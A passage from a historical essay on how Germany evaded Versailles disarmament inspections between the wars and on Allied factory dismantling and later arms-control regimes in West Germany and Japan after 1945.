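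Working abroad also gave the Germans a legal argument. Article 168 of the Treaty of Versailles closed every arms works that the Allies had not approved, but German officials maintained that it did not apply to private firms in other countries, even if the army subsidised them and retired officers worked for them. Burns and Urquidi think this was probably a legal way round the treaty, though against its spirit. Tanner treats the work in the Soviet Union as a violation. Whether or not the work abroad was legal, the Allies had no right to inspect it.

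### Soviet factories and bases

The Germans wanted a place to build and test forbidden weapons and train men to use them, while the Soviets wanted industrial technology and instructors. Both also hoped to be rid of Poland, as the historian Ian Johnson explains in War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind*. Seeckt's first envoy to Moscow, the former Turkish war minister Enver Pasha, crash-landed in Lithuania in 1919 with secret German army papers, and a junior German officer had to break him out of jail to keep the papers from the Allies. Enver reached Moscow the following year.

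The German army began its work in the Soviet Union with arms production. On 15 March 1922, a month before the two governments restored normal relations at Rapallo, it signed a preliminary contract with the aircraft maker Junkers for a plant there. Junkers took over a factory at Fili, outside Moscow. *German-Soviet cooperation*, a short online history, reports that the firm moved 1,300 employees to Fili and supplied half of the Soviet-built aircraft that the Soviet air force received in 1924–25. Other German firms took over Soviet works for artillery, grenades, rifles and poison gas. Seeckt hoped these factories would one day supply a German army at war with France, but most of them failed in the poor Soviet economy, and even Junkers lost heavily.

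The losses led to the scheme's exposure. The owner of Junkers gave details to members of the German parliament, and on 3 December 1926 the Manchester Guardian reported that munitions were reaching Germany from Russia. The German government fell over the scandal. The Allies took no action, even when the Soviets confirmed the story. Nine days after the report, they signed the Geneva protocol that set the date for withdrawing their inspectors. According to Tanner, the Allies responded this way because they now feared a German-Soviet alliance more than breaches of the disarmament terms.

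After the scandal the two armies expanded the part of their cooperation that needed little industry. They shared an airfield, a tank school and two gas-testing sites. The airfield was at Lipetsk, about 500 kilometres southeast of Moscow, and all seven German aircraft makers secretly sent prototypes there. Johnson counts nearly 1,000 German pilots, observers, mechanics and engineers who lived at the base at some time. Far fewer fliers trained there, with Burns and Urquidi giving about 120 fighter pilots up to 1933 and nearly 100 observers up to 1930, when the army moved observer training to Brunswick, in Germany.

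At Kazan, 800 kilometres east of Moscow, engineers from Krupp, Daimler and M.A.N. tested tank designs while German and Soviet officers trained together. According to Johnson, this work led to the Panzer I through IV, which made up most of Germany's tank production in the Second World War.

The army got much less from its gas programme. From 1922 it financed a plant near Samara to make chlorine and phosgene, but the Soviets complained that the Germans were withholding information, and the plant closed in 1925. Scientists then tested new gases and ways of spreading them at Podosinki, near Moscow, and Tomka, near Samara. These trials convinced German commanders that gas did not suit the mobile warfare they were planning. At home, large chemical firms such as I.G. Farben refused to help, apparently because they feared for their foreign business. By 1931 staff officers were asking whether to continue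 the programme.

Hitler ended the joint work in 1933. By then it had given the army tested designs and several hundred people who knew how to use them, but very little production capacity.

### Front companies and foreign branches

In 1922 Krupp set up a company in the Netherlands called Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), meaning "engineering office for shipbuilding". Krupp's naval designers from Kiel worked there on submarines, with a subsidy from the German navy, and foreign yards built their designs. A 750-ton boat built at Cádiz in Spain became the model for the later U-25 and U-26, and 250-ton boats built in Finland were the prototypes for U-1 to U-24. German crews trained in Spain, Finland and the Netherlands, so the navy already had proven designs and experienced men when it began building submarines again in 1935.

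German aircraft firms did their military design work in foreign branches: Heinkel in Sweden, Dornier in Switzerland and Rohrbach in Denmark. They did not always keep this work secret. Rohrbach advertised military aircraft from its Copenhagen branch in its catalogue, which is how Marshal Foch's military committee learned of the offer in January 1929.

Krupp also controlled the Bofors gun works in Sweden from 1925 to 1935. In these years Krupp appears to have designed and tested at least eight new types of artillery, including a self-propelled gun, at Bofors and in Berlin and Essen. A Krupp memorandum that surfaced after the Second World War mentions a formal agreement of January 1922 between the firm and the defence ministry to circumvent the treaty. Burns and Urquidi note that nobody has produced the agreement itself.

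### Prototypes, plans and loopholes at home

In 1928, a year after the inspectors left, the army paid Krupp, Daimler and Rheinmetall to design and build two light tanks each. About 18 months later it ordered a heavier type. In 1931 it had ten tanks in operation. Gustav Krupp boasted in 1942 that the basic principles of tank turrets and armament had been settled by 1926, but he said this during the war, when having long defied Versailles reflected well on him.

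Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, the British military attaché in Berlin, described in his report on 1931 how the German army could get around the treaty's ban on anti-tank guns. Regiments received dummy guns with wooden barrels, but the carriage, shield, sights and aiming gear were real and made of steel. He estimated that if the army secretly made barrels and kept them in regimental stores, it could equip every unit with working guns in a few hours. The navy used a similar method in 1932, when it built fast boats with torpedo tubes, then removed the tubes and stored them in its arsenal.

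Some of Germany's most useful rearmament work was legal. Article 190 limited new armoured ships to 10,000 tons but did not limit the size of their guns, and no article limited spending on them. The navy therefore spent heavily on saving weight. In 1928 it laid down the first "pocket battleship", which had a welded hull, diesel engines and six 11-inch guns. British, French and American cruisers were faster, but the Washington naval treaty of 1922 restricted new ones to 8-inch guns. British officials worried about the German design but took no steps to stop it.

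The army also planned how to convert civilian industry for war. This work was nearly impossible for outsiders to detect because it consisted of tables and correspondence. General Milne, the chief of the British general staff, reported in January 1930 that the German federation of industry was collecting figures on how much armour plate and other war material each factory could make and how far it could expand. His staff had also found large subsidies to arms firms in the German budget.

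Berenice Carroll, a historian who studied the records of the army's Ordnance Office, concluded that the Germans put more effort into preparing for a rapid increase in output than into illegal production. The army's own figures support her. In a top-secret survey of 1928, German planners found only three unauthorised firms making rifles, machine guns, artillery or ammunition. Current and planned cartridge output came to less than 100 million a month, but the 21-division army the planners had in mind would need 250 million.

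### The secret stocks of February 1927

On 26 February 1927, less than four weeks after the Control Commission dissolved, General Wilhelm Heye, Seeckt's successor, told the German cabinet that the army was hiding about 350,000 rifles, 12,000 machine guns, 400 mine throwers, 600 light guns and 75 heavy ones, as well as depots of clothing and vehicles. The ammunition would last one day of battle.

The inspectors had clearly missed many weapons, but these were a small part of what Germany once had. For every hundred rifles that Germany had destroyed or handed over, the army still had six to eight, depending on which published total is used. The equivalent figure was nine to 14 for machine guns and one or two for artillery pieces. Heye did not say how many of the remaining weapons dated from the war, so his figures do not show whether the inspectors had failed to find old stocks or failed to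 stop new production.

The rifles would have been enough for the 300,000 men in 21 divisions. But Heye complained that the army had no pilots, tanks or gas weapons and lacked heavy artillery, and Admiral Hans Zenker added that the navy had no aircraft or submarines. Both men had reason to stress shortages, and Heye was hoping for more illegal production. Still, they are unlikely to have hidden whole categories of weapons from the cabinet just after admitting so much to it.

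### An unused right, 1927 to 1933

After the Control Commission dissolved, some Allied military experts stayed in Germany until 1930, but they had no general right to visit sites. The League of Nations could order an investigation under Article 213 but never did.

The Allies did carry out one small inspection, of fortifications that Germany had agreed to demolish on its eastern border. The Allies had wanted 88 new works demolished, Germany had offered 20, and the two sides had settled on 28. Germany refused to admit inspection teams because they looked like a return of the Control Commission, but it accepted visits by individual Allied experts. By mid-1927 the experts had confirmed that all 28 works were gone.

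Foch's committee kept collecting evidence from German newspapers and trade catalogues and sending complaints to the Conference of Ambassadors. Many of the complaints were trivial, such as one about a German general and two defence ministry officers who had attended a ski championship in the demilitarised zone. Others, such as a report of seaplanes in the naval manoeuvres of September 1928, deserved an answer. The British representative refused to sign any protest, arguing that German disarmament was now the League's responsibility, but his government did not take the complaints to the League either. Burns and Urquidi found only one complaint from 1930, and the Conference dissolved in 1931.

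Ordinary Germans, whom the Control Commission had once paid for tips, also had less reason to come forward. The Timaru Herald's *Has Germany Disarmed?* (1927) reported that in March 1927 a German court sentenced the editor of a communist newspaper to a year in prison for claiming in print that Krupp had made 40,000 machine guns the year before. The claim was probably false, since Heye had just counted 12,000 in all the secret stocks, but the prison sentence gave people who knew of real violations a reason to keep quiet.

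Even so, the British were well informed. Milne listed eight kinds of violation in 1930, including illegal production at eight plants and the use of firms in Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Finland. His staff found evidence of the forbidden General Staff in the defence ministry's telephone directory. He did not think the German army threatened peace yet, but he believed its leaders were preparing for a large expansion later. Two years later, Marshall-Cornwall thought the violations so far were minor and mostly defensive, and that it was short-sighted to insist on the restrictions forever.

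Burns and Urquidi conclude that attachés and intelligence officers were as effective at uncovering violations as the inspectors had been. This is convincing for open activity such as manoeuvres, but less so for factories, because Milne admitted that not much was known about illegal production.

Carroll found that rearmament did not speed up noticeably after the inspectors left, and she gives several reasons. The limits had become part of German law. The governments of the time did not want to endanger their foreign policy, and many Germans supported disarmament on principle. Foreign intelligence might still detect violations, and the League might impose sanctions. Industrialists sympathetic to the army were often afraid to take part. Burns and Urquidi add the cost of rearming, especially after the depression of 1929. Most of these restraints depended on who governed Germany.

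### Known violations and no response, 1933 to 1936

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and at first changed little about rearmament. The army had already planned to add about 20 men to each infantry company that spring. In October he withdrew Germany from the Disarmament Conference in Geneva, where governments were negotiating general limits on arms, and announced that it would leave the League. Late that year he ordered the army to expand to 300,000 men in 21 divisions.

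The French learned of Germany's target almost immediately. On 25 October 1933 General Gamelin, a senior French commander, told the British military attaché in Paris that Germany was working towards 21 divisions and had about 140,000 men. Historians have since put the number that autumn at 110,000 or 160,000. Gamelin also said that German arms makers had moved from prototypes to small experimental series, but had not yet begun the mass production that would mean preparation for war.

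By then the French government had been trying for months to get the British to look at its evidence of German rearmament. It had compiled a dossier and sent it to the British Foreign Office on 4 August for comment. The British had not acknowledged it by 22 September, when the French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, raised it with Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary. In November Simon replied that it would be unwise to accuse Germany before the League under Article 213 while disarmament talks continued, and that there was therefore no point in examining the evidence. The British ambassador in Paris pointed out that the War Office agreed with 90 per cent of it.

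In December Simon gave a different reason. He said that the British information came from secret sources and that his government could not offer most of it as proof. A government that publishes a spy's report may lose the spy, and the accused state can deny the report. An inspector's report is meant for public use, but the Allies had given up their inspectors in 1927. France could still present its own evidence, but when it prepared to do so, the Foreign Office warned on 22 January 1934 that this would cause "a direct conflict between our two countries". France apparently dropped the matter.

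The British wanted a new disarmament agreement that would replace the Versailles limits and legalise some of Germany's illegal arms in return for temporary restrictions. Neither France nor Germany would accept this. About three months after the warning to Paris, the Foreign Office admitted in a memorandum that British officials had tended to accept the violations as inevitable.

Britain and France were also not allies, although others assumed they were. Johnson, in *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*, describes how a British and American promise to defend France lapsed when the US Senate rejected the Versailles treaty. A draft Anglo-French alliance collapsed in 1922 when the French prime minister resigned. Later in the 1920s, British planners reluctantly prepared for a possible war against France.

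French intelligence had good information but combined it into inflated estimates. The Evening Post's *Military Strength* (December 1933) carried an estimate by General Debeney, a member of France's Supreme Council of War, that Germany had about 2.7 million men available. Only 140,000 of these were regular soldiers; the rest included a million Nazi storm troopers and 1.3 million war veterans under forty. Debeney also thought Germany could build 2,500 aircraft a month, when it was building about 30. Estimates like this made a confrontation look far more dangerous than it was. When Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, the French did not realise how superior their own army was.

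Hitler seems to have taken the risk of sanctions seriously. The Saar, a coal region that Germany had lost control of in 1919, was due to vote on its future in January 1935. The Germans feared that France would occupy it if they broke the treaty too openly. Germany regained the Saar on 1 March. On 9 March Hitler announced that Germany had an air force, and on 16 March he brought back conscription and raised the army's target to 36 divisions.

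### How much the evasion mattered

Johnson argues that secret work with the Soviet Union made fast rearmament possible. German firms could begin mass production from prototypes they had tested between 1926 and 1933. By building only a few of each, they had kept up with foreign armies at a fraction of the cost. The University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance*, which summarises his book, goes further, claiming that Germany could not otherwise have built its forces in six years.

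Burns and Urquidi's figures show how little Germany could produce when Hitler took power.

| | Early 1927 | 1931 | 1933 | 1934 to 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army strength | about 100,000 | about 100,000 | 102,000 to 130,000 in April | 240,000 to 290,000 in autumn 1934 |
| Tanks | none | 10 in operation | 5 delivered by Krupp in August | 100 delivered by Krupp in 1934 |
| Military aircraft | none | 70 | about 30 built a month | 425 built a month in 1936 |
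| Submarines | none | none | none | first ones built in 1935 |
| Ammunition | one day of battle | not given | 14 days of war with Poland | not given |

The army needed more than 18 months to reach the 21 divisions that Hitler ordered in late 1933, because it lacked weapons, equipment and properly trained reserves. According to *Germany's Armed Strength*, an April 1936 article in the British magazine The Spectator, the aircraft industry had only about 7,000 workers in 1933, and Hermann Göring had to buy 176 engines and eight aircraft from British and American factories. The article is wrong that Germany had no experience of building warplanes, as the trials of fighters at Lipetsk show, but Germany still needed engines to build a large air force.

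Johnson's argument is compatible with these figures because evasion helped with some tasks and not others. For infantry divisions, the slowest task was making enough ordinary weapons and ammunition. The Allied destruction of stocks and machinery slowed this production, and years of secret design work could do little to speed it up because German engineers already knew how to make a rifle.

Design was the slowest part of producing tanks. Krupp, Daimler and Rheinmetall received their first contracts for light tanks in 1928, and Krupp delivered its first five production tanks about five years later, in August 1933. If the army had obeyed the treaty and started design work only in late 1933, then worked at the same pace, it would have received its first tanks in late 1938. Evasion probably saved less than five years, because Hitler would have paid for faster work and German firms could have copied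 foreign models. But even a delay of two or three years would have mattered a great deal to an army that invaded Poland in 1939. Evasion similarly saved the navy time on submarines, which it could start building in 1935 because IvS had already arranged for the prototypes to be built and tested.

### Whether disarmament failed

Richard Shuster argues in *German Disarmament After World War I* (2006) that the inspectors destroyed Germany's ability to threaten European security, and that this success disappeared as the Allies came to want different things. The evidence for the first claim is strong. Allied engineers found about twice as many arms facilities as the Germans had reported, and they had shell presses, gun lathes and powder plants destroyed. General Bingham, who led the Commission's work on armaments, stated in 1924 that 6,920 of nearly 7,000 inspected factories had complied, though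 he would not rule out Germany converting them back to war production. Heye's report to the German cabinet confirms how weak the army was in 1927.

General Morgan, who condemned the withdrawal of the inspectors, gave a much darker account in his 1946 book *Assize of Arms* and was more critical than Bingham about the factories. Johnson quotes a similar verdict from what he identifies as the Control Commission's final report, that Germany "has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming". This is a fair description of what the German army wanted, but it is wrong to say that Germany never disarmed, because its army had no tanks and only one day's ammunition.

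Tanner takes a middle position. He points out that even if Germany had mobilised every man it had trained illegally, its army would have been smaller than the active French army alone. But he thinks the political damage eventually outweighed any gain in security, because foreign officers entering factories at will humiliated and embittered the German public. He blames the imposed terms less than he blames the other members of the League, who never disarmed as Germany had been led to expect.

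Writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 1933, Wilhelm Groener argued that the Treaty of Versailles' ban on conscription had driven young Germans into paramilitary groups, including the Nazis. Groener, a retired general, had a stake in the matter. He had become defence minister in January 1928, the year the army commissioned its light tanks, and *The New Minister of the Reichswehr, Wilhelm Groener*, from German History in Documents and Images, describes his appointment as the end of political control over the army.

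His argument also fits the dates badly. By one estimate that Burns and Urquidi cite, the paramilitary groups were largest around 1924, shrank until 1929 and grew again when the economy collapsed. The ban on conscription was in force throughout, so it cannot explain why membership fell and then rose. It may help explain why so many groups formed in 1919, when demobilised soldiers had few other places to go.

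The timing condition shows more exactly what went wrong after 1933. Germany took over 18 months from Hitler's order to reconstitute 21 divisions, and in March 1935 its standing army was still smaller than the British or the French. Detection took no time, since the French had compiled their dossier before Hitler gave the order. If France and Britain had needed six months to prepare a response, they would have had about a year to agree on one.

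Britain and France had time to confront Germany but did not. Between August 1933 and January 1934, Britain considered confronting Germany and decided against it, and France would not act alone. Germany completed its 21 divisions by the middle of 1935. That June, Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany to have submarines, and Hitler had already authorised the first twelve.

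## Factory dismantling in occupied Germany and Japan, and the controls that followed

In February 1945, almost ten years after Germany openly broke the Treaty of Versailles, Allied leaders meeting at Yalta promised to break up "for all time" the German General Staff, which they blamed for repeatedly reviving German militarism. They also promised to eliminate or control all industry that could serve military production. After 1918 the victors had sent inspectors into a country that still governed itself, but this time they occupied and governed all of Germany, so German officials could not delay Allied officers' entry to factories.

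They also aimed at far more than arms plants. At Potsdam that summer, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban German production of arms, aircraft and seagoing ships, to limit production of metals, chemicals and machinery to Germany's peacetime needs, and to destroy any capacity above that or remove it as reparations. TIME's *From Yalta to Paris* calls the systematic dismantling of factories for reparations an innovation, meant to avoid the impossible demands for money that followed the First World War. The Soviet Union could take what it wanted from its own zone and would receive a quarter of the plant dismantled in the western zones, partly in exchange for food and raw materials.

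Dismantling therefore had to both disarm Germany and compensate its victims. Countries waiting for machinery wanted a high estimate of how much Germany could spare, while the powers that had to feed the Germans in their zones had reason to want a low one.

### Setting a ceiling for a whole economy

The four occupying powers, now including France, settled the estimate in the Level of Industry Plan of March 1946. OMGUS's *A year of Potsdam, the German economy since the surrender*, the American military government's account of its first year, reports that the four powers' economists met 64 times in six months to agree on it.

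The economists began with a rule from Potsdam, that Germans should live no better than the average European outside Britain and the Soviet Union. They assumed a population of 66.5 million in 1949 and worked out what it would consume. At 1.7 pairs of shoes a head, for example, Germany would need 113 million pairs a year. Germany would have to import some of its food and raw materials, so they planned three billion marks of exports, at 1936 prices, to pay for them. They then estimated how much steel, machinery, chemicals and electricity all this production required. Any capacity above those amounts was available for reparations.

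The plan left Germany enough capacity to make 7.5 million tons of steel a year, which OMGUS puts at 39 per cent of 1936 production, but allowed it to produce only 5.8 million tons. Where practicable, Germany was to keep its older steelworks and give up the newer ones. The plan also cut machine tool capacity to 11.4 per cent of the 1938 level and limited the tools' type and size. The inspectors of the 1920s had often spared machine tools because they were dual-use. Industry as a whole would fall to between 50 and 55 per cent of its 1938 level.

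The plan also eliminated equipment for making 14 kinds of product:

- synthetic petrol and oil, synthetic rubber and synthetic ammonia;
- ball and taper roller bearings, certain heavy machine tools and heavy tractors;
- primary aluminium, magnesium, beryllium and vanadium made from steelmaking slag;
- radioactive materials, strong hydrogen peroxide, war chemicals and radio transmitters.

Some of these bans would have hurt civilians at once. Farmers needed fertiliser made from synthetic ammonia, and almost every machine needs bearings. The occupiers therefore let Germany keep its ammonia, bearing, synthetic fuel and synthetic rubber plants until it could import the products and pay for them.

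General Lucius Clay, the deputy American military governor, did not regard most of the plan's numbers as permanent. According to a US State Department telegram of March 1946, he said the plan was meant to let removals start early, and that only parts of it, such as the steel limit, were long-term disarmament measures. OMGUS likewise expected a peace treaty to contain the lasting controls, and admitted that it would be almost a miracle for a compromise between four governments to have no faults.

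### Higher ceilings and shorter lists

The plan assumed that the occupiers would run Germany as a single economy, which they never did. Goods hardly moved between the zones, and the Americans and British had to pay for food that their zones could neither grow nor afford to import. In August 1947 they raised the industrial ceilings for their two zones, which they now administered together. German History in Documents and Images' *Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones* (1947) gives the new figures, which are higher than the old ones even though they cover only part of the country.

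| Industry | March 1946, all Germany | August 1947, British and American zones |
|---|---|---|
| Steel output a year | 5.8 million tons | 10.7 million tons |
| Machine tools, at 1936 prices | 74 million marks | 170 million marks |
| Heavy machinery | 31% of 1938 capacity | about 80% of pre-war output |
| Light machinery | 50% of 1938 capacity | 119% of pre-war output |
| Basic chemicals | 40% of 1936 capacity | about pre-war output |
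| Passenger cars a year | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| Industry as a whole | 50 to 55% of 1938 | about the 1936 level |

The two governments argued that their zones held at least six million more people than in 1936 and would have to export at least 15 per cent more to feed them. Textile and pottery makers could not earn that much, so the metal, machinery and chemical industries had to. The 1946 plan had cut these same industries most severely to prevent another war. France worried about how fast Germany would recover. It wanted assurances written into a concrete agreement, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Western Allies on the Desired Level of Industry in Their Zones* (1947).

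Even counting machines did not settle how much a country could produce. A CIA file from the period compares French and British estimates of how many machine tools the western zones would need under the planned level of industry. The French estimate was 700,000, while the British one could be put at 800,000. The French assumed that factories would use their machines 71 per cent of the time, up from 61 per cent in 1936, so the same machines would produce about 16 per cent more. Setting a limit on machine tools therefore also requires a guess about how heavily factories will use them.

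Dismantling went slowly. OMGUS reports that about 17,000 people in the American zone were working on reparations in the summer of 1946, and that the four powers had confirmed 156 plants for removal. Demolition crews blew up explosives works that had no obvious peacetime use. In the British zone, the authorities had declared 440 plants available by November 1946, but Hansard (1946) records that crews were dismantling only seven of them, a year and a half after the surrender. By January 1947 the Allies had allocated 60 of the 440 to particular countries, a minister told parliament (Hansard, 1947).

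Choosing what to take from a plant was also awkward. When the British were disposing of the Blohm and Voss shipyard in Hamburg, a member of parliament asked whether they would remove even its sawmill and turbine repair shop. The minister answered that the whole plant was due for removal (Hansard, 1946).

The Soviet authorities worked faster and less predictably. The Anglo-American plan of 1947 noted that Berlin's electrical industry had been almost totally dismantled. A raw CIA intelligence report describes waves of dismantling in the Soviet zone, including one that began just after the occupiers had said there would be no more. It also says the Soviets turned about 130 plants into Soviet state property in September 1946. That kept the machines running in Germany for Soviet benefit, which suggests that the Soviets cared more about the plants' output than about removing them.

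The 1946 ceilings would have closed 1,636 factories in the British and American zones. After the revision, the two powers published much shorter lists of factories to close. The British military governor declared his October 1947 list final, except for the banned industries. In April 1949 the three western powers shortened the programme again to fit the Marshall Plan, the US-funded reconstruction of Europe. Papers Past's *Sharp Reduction*, a press report from that month, also described this decision as final.

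### Workers, Adenauer and the Petersberg Agreement

Each reduction gave Germans a reason to delay the remaining work, because a plant still standing at the next revision might be spared permanently. In 1949 workers at several plants in the Ruhr refused to help with dismantling or blocked the crews, and the occupiers sometimes had to send troops. The Allies were also financing German recovery that year, which made it difficult to explain to steelworkers why their furnaces were being dismantled.

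Konrad Adenauer, who became West Germany's first chancellor that September, asked the western powers to stop dismantling factories. In November the US State Department sent its negotiators a list of what they could concede, including the synthetic oil and rubber plants, several large steelworks and an end to all dismantling in Berlin. On 22 November the two sides signed the Petersberg Agreement, which spared 18 plants, 11 of which made synthetic oil or rubber (text in German History in Documents and Images). At two chemical works, Leverkusen and Hüls, the Allies still reserved certain research equipment they thought important for security.

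Only seven months earlier, the same powers had ordered the removal or destruction of the equipment at Leverkusen and Hüls that made butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, according to the Oil and Gas Journal's *Future of German Synthetics Industry* (1949).

Adenauer had to promise cooperation with demilitarisation and accept a seat on the international board controlling the Ruhr. Kurt Schumacher, the opposition leader, called him "chancellor of the Allies" in parliament, which suspended Schumacher for 20 sittings when he refused to retract the remark. According to a CBS broadcast of the time, reprinted in *Adenauer Negotiates Greater Sovereignty for West Germany* (2017), most West Germans nevertheless welcomed the agreement, and economists expected it to save about 50,000 jobs.

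The agreement saved the plants but still restricted what they could make. Bans on synthetic fuel and rubber lasted until the spring of 1951, when the western powers replaced them with licences and capacity controls. The new rules covered equipment such as blast furnaces, forging presses of more than 2,000 tons and the more powerful radio valves. Within five years, the western powers had gone from removing machines, to leaving them in place under a ban, to licensing their use.

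### What dismantling took from West Germany

The figures in the revised plan of 1947 are evidence of how little the programme could achieve. The plan kept enough heavy machinery capacity for 80 per cent of pre-war production and made the remaining 35 per cent of existing capacity available for removal, so existing capacity must have been about 23 per cent above the pre-war level. By the same calculation, capacity was about 55 per cent above the pre-war level in light machinery and between 67 and 100 per cent above it in chemicals, where much of the growth was in explosives. Germany had built so much during the war that two years after its defeat, despite the bombing and the first removals, these industries were still larger than before the war. If the western powers had removed everything the plan made available, they would mostly have removed the wartime growth.

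Economic historians have reached a similar conclusion for the economy as a whole. According to *Audit of defeat*, a study of postwar conditions, West Germany had more productive assets, and more modern ones, on the eve of its recovery than ever before. War damage and dismantling together must therefore have removed less than Germans had added. Contemporaries saw ruined cities and expected the factories to be in the same state. In June 1947 OMGUS forecast that merely repairing the damaged homes in its area would take about 30 years. The recovery that followed was so fast that people called it a miracle.

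Individual removals did have some effect. A firm that lost its only large press could not make large forgings until it bought another. But steel and machine tools were available again within a few years, and the engineers were still there. By the early 1950s, how quickly West Germany could rebuild most of its conventional arms production depended more on political permission than on missing equipment.

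### Japan: arsenals, cyclotrons and the reversal

The Americans, under General Douglas MacArthur, controlled Japan through its own government. Takako Ueta, in Tanner's volume, describes Directive No. 3 of 22 September 1945, which banned the production of arms, warships and all aircraft, including civilian ones. Firms that had made such products had to apply before converting their plants to consumer goods. The directive also ordered firms whose plants had made steel, chemicals, machine tools and other basic goods to preserve those plants' equipment and records for inspection. The occupiers destroyed equipment useful only for war and eventually returned much of the rest, including the scrap, to the Japanese government.

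President Truman had put Edwin Pauley, an oil executive, in charge of reparations policy. At the end of 1945 Pauley recommended removing the machinery of Japan's arsenals and aircraft factories, along with much of its steel, shipbuilding and machine-tool capacity, and giving it to the Asian countries Japan had attacked. The United States carried out only an early instalment of these removals, mainly of machine tools from army and navy arsenals, and stopped in 1949.

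The occupiers moved much faster against physics laboratories. Directive No. 3 banned research on separating uranium-235, the isotope used in the Hiroshima bomb, and required the government to report on all its scientific laboratories. On 23 November 1945 American forces destroyed Japan's cyclotrons. Cyclotrons accelerate charged particles in a magnetic field, and scientists used them to study atomic nuclei and make radioactive tracers for biology and medicine.

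American physicists protested that the cyclotrons were research instruments and that destroying them did nothing to prevent a Japanese bomb. The US War Department later admitted that it had made a mistake. The suspicion had some basis, since American engineers had separated uranium in machines derived from the cyclotron, but they had needed an enormous plant to do it. The soldiers destroyed the cyclotrons because they were nuclear physics equipment, without asking how long it would take to make bomb material with them. The destruction left Japanese physicists' knowledge intact and deprived medical and biological research of a useful tool.

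In June 1946 the Americans proposed a treaty among the four main Allies to keep Japan disarmed, but over the next two years they came to see Japan as a partner against the Soviet Union. A National Security Council paper of October 1948, shaped by George Kennan of the State Department, called for a brief, general peace treaty that was as nonpunitive as possible. It moved the aim of the occupation from demilitarisation to economic recovery and recommended a stronger police force. MacArthur's headquarters gradually lifted the restrictions on war-supporting industry. On 8 July 1950, two weeks after the Korean War began, MacArthur ordered Japan to set up a National Police Reserve, which grew into Japan's present armed forces.

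Australia still wanted limits on Japanese weapons, supervision of arms imports and the destruction of shipbuilding capacity beyond peacetime needs. The United States refused and instead offered Australia and New Zealand a defence pact that promised help if Japan ever attacked. Australia accepted the pact. The peace treaty of September 1951 set no limits on Japanese arms and provided for no inspectors.

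### An arms control agency among allies

The Korean War changed policy in Germany too. The western powers wanted West German soldiers, but France feared them. France proposed a treaty for a common European army that would have required permits for most arms production in member countries and made nearly all of West Germany, including the Ruhr, ineligible for them. The French parliament dropped the treaty in August 1954. Two months later the western governments revised an older alliance, the Brussels Treaty, to create the Western European Union (WEU), with West Germany and Italy as new members. West Germany could then join NATO, and the WEU's Agency for the Control of Armaments would monitor what it built.

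Adenauer declared that West Germany would not make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. It also gave up making long-range and guided missiles, influence mines, strategic bombers, warships above 3,000 tons and submarines above 350 tons. Dankward Gerhold points out in the German chapter of Tanner that West Germany could still own the weapons it had agreed not to make. It could buy them from its allies, who would then know exactly what it had. The limits also protected the allies' technological lead, which may partly explain why the allies later favored them.

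The Agency opened in Paris in June 1955 with a staff of 52. It had to check that West Germany was not making forbidden weapons and to compare the major arms held by every member on the European mainland with agreed levels. Early each year it asked members in a questionnaire what arms they held on 1 January and where, what they expected to make, buy or receive during the year, and what they would have on 31 December. It compared the answers with NATO figures, factory reports, newspapers, trade journals and advertisements. Defence budgets were especially useful, because a country that bought more tanks than it declared would still have to pay for them.

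Inspectors then visited a sample of sites, usually in teams of three. They gave at least five working days' notice and could question managers, copy from records and enter workshops and stores. At a depot, they checked the books against the declared total and counted the equipment, though there was too much ammunition to count in full. At a factory, they compared output with the year's declared demand and with the plant's capacity. This was harder because a firm might overproduce for innocent reasons, such as making up for a shortfall the year before. The Agency's director, Admiral Cantù, thought such figures became accurate enough only after several years of visits to the same plant.

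Between 1968 and 1973 the Agency averaged 70 inspections a year in seven countries. The Control Commission had made 70 visits to German sites every two or three days. The Agency also inspected firms that could have made arms but did not, and the Versailles treaty had never clearly provided for such inspections.

The Agency's access had several gaps. Its staff could not inspect forces or depots under NATO command alone, so in practice they accompanied visits led by NATO officials. British territory was outside the system. If the Agency suspected a plant that was missing from a member's list, its director had to approach that government and, if necessary, the WEU Council. He could then order a visit, but not a full inspection until the plant was on the list. A 1957 convention would have settled access to private firms and provided a tribunal for disputes, but France never ratified it. From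 1960 France also ignored the rule that the Council should set the level of French nuclear weapons on the continent. Gerhold still judges that the system worked satisfactorily, because the members, above all West Germany, wanted to show they were complying.

West Germany escaped most of the limits by requesting changes to them. Each change required a recommendation from NATO's supreme commander in Europe and a two-thirds vote in the WEU Council. The Council made 11 changes to the production limits, six of them for the navy. One of these, in 1968, tightened the rules by banning nuclear propulsion for warships, the same year West Germany put a nuclear-powered merchant ship into service.

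German naval officers had shown early on how friendly the process could be. They thought the separate ceiling on the size of their fleet was too low. By Gerhold's account, they deliberately left a letter describing a mission that would justify a larger fleet on a desk at the supreme commander's headquarters. The commander signed it about a month later, in July 1955, and the WEU raised the ceiling.

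The production limits began to bother West Germany only in the 1970s, when its shipyards ran short of work and foreign customers wanted larger warships than it was allowed to build. The Council dropped the shipbuilding limits in July 1980 and the remaining limits on conventional weapons in June 1984. Only the Soviet Union protested. One obstacle had been what to do with the Agency's employees. The Council gave them new work on arms control studies and ended the checks on conventional stocks on 1 January 1986, but kept the checks on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

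### Japan's limits on itself

Japan had no comparable agency and wrote its own rules. Article 9 of the constitution, in force since May 1947, renounces war and bars Japan from ever maintaining "war potential". Japanese governments have read this as allowing the minimum needed for self-defence but excluding weapons such as long-range bombers and intercontinental missiles. A 1953 law required ministerial permission to make or repair guns, ammunition and explosives. In 1967 the government restricted arms exports and declared that Japan would not possess, make or admit nuclear weapons. In 1976 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which brought in outside nuclear inspection.

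The government also kept defence spending below one per cent of national product until 1986. When it dropped the rule, spending rose to 1.004 per cent the following year and was back below one per cent by 1990. The habit of low spending apparently no longer depended on the rule. Japanese governments have since relaxed several of these limits, most of which were policies that a later cabinet could change.

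### Why neither state returned to aggression

Inspection cannot be the main reason both countries stayed peaceful, because Japan had almost none outside the nuclear field. The Agency made 70 visits a year across seven countries and might have missed a determined effort to cheat in West Germany. The loss of factories explains even less, since both countries soon had the industry to build large modern forces.

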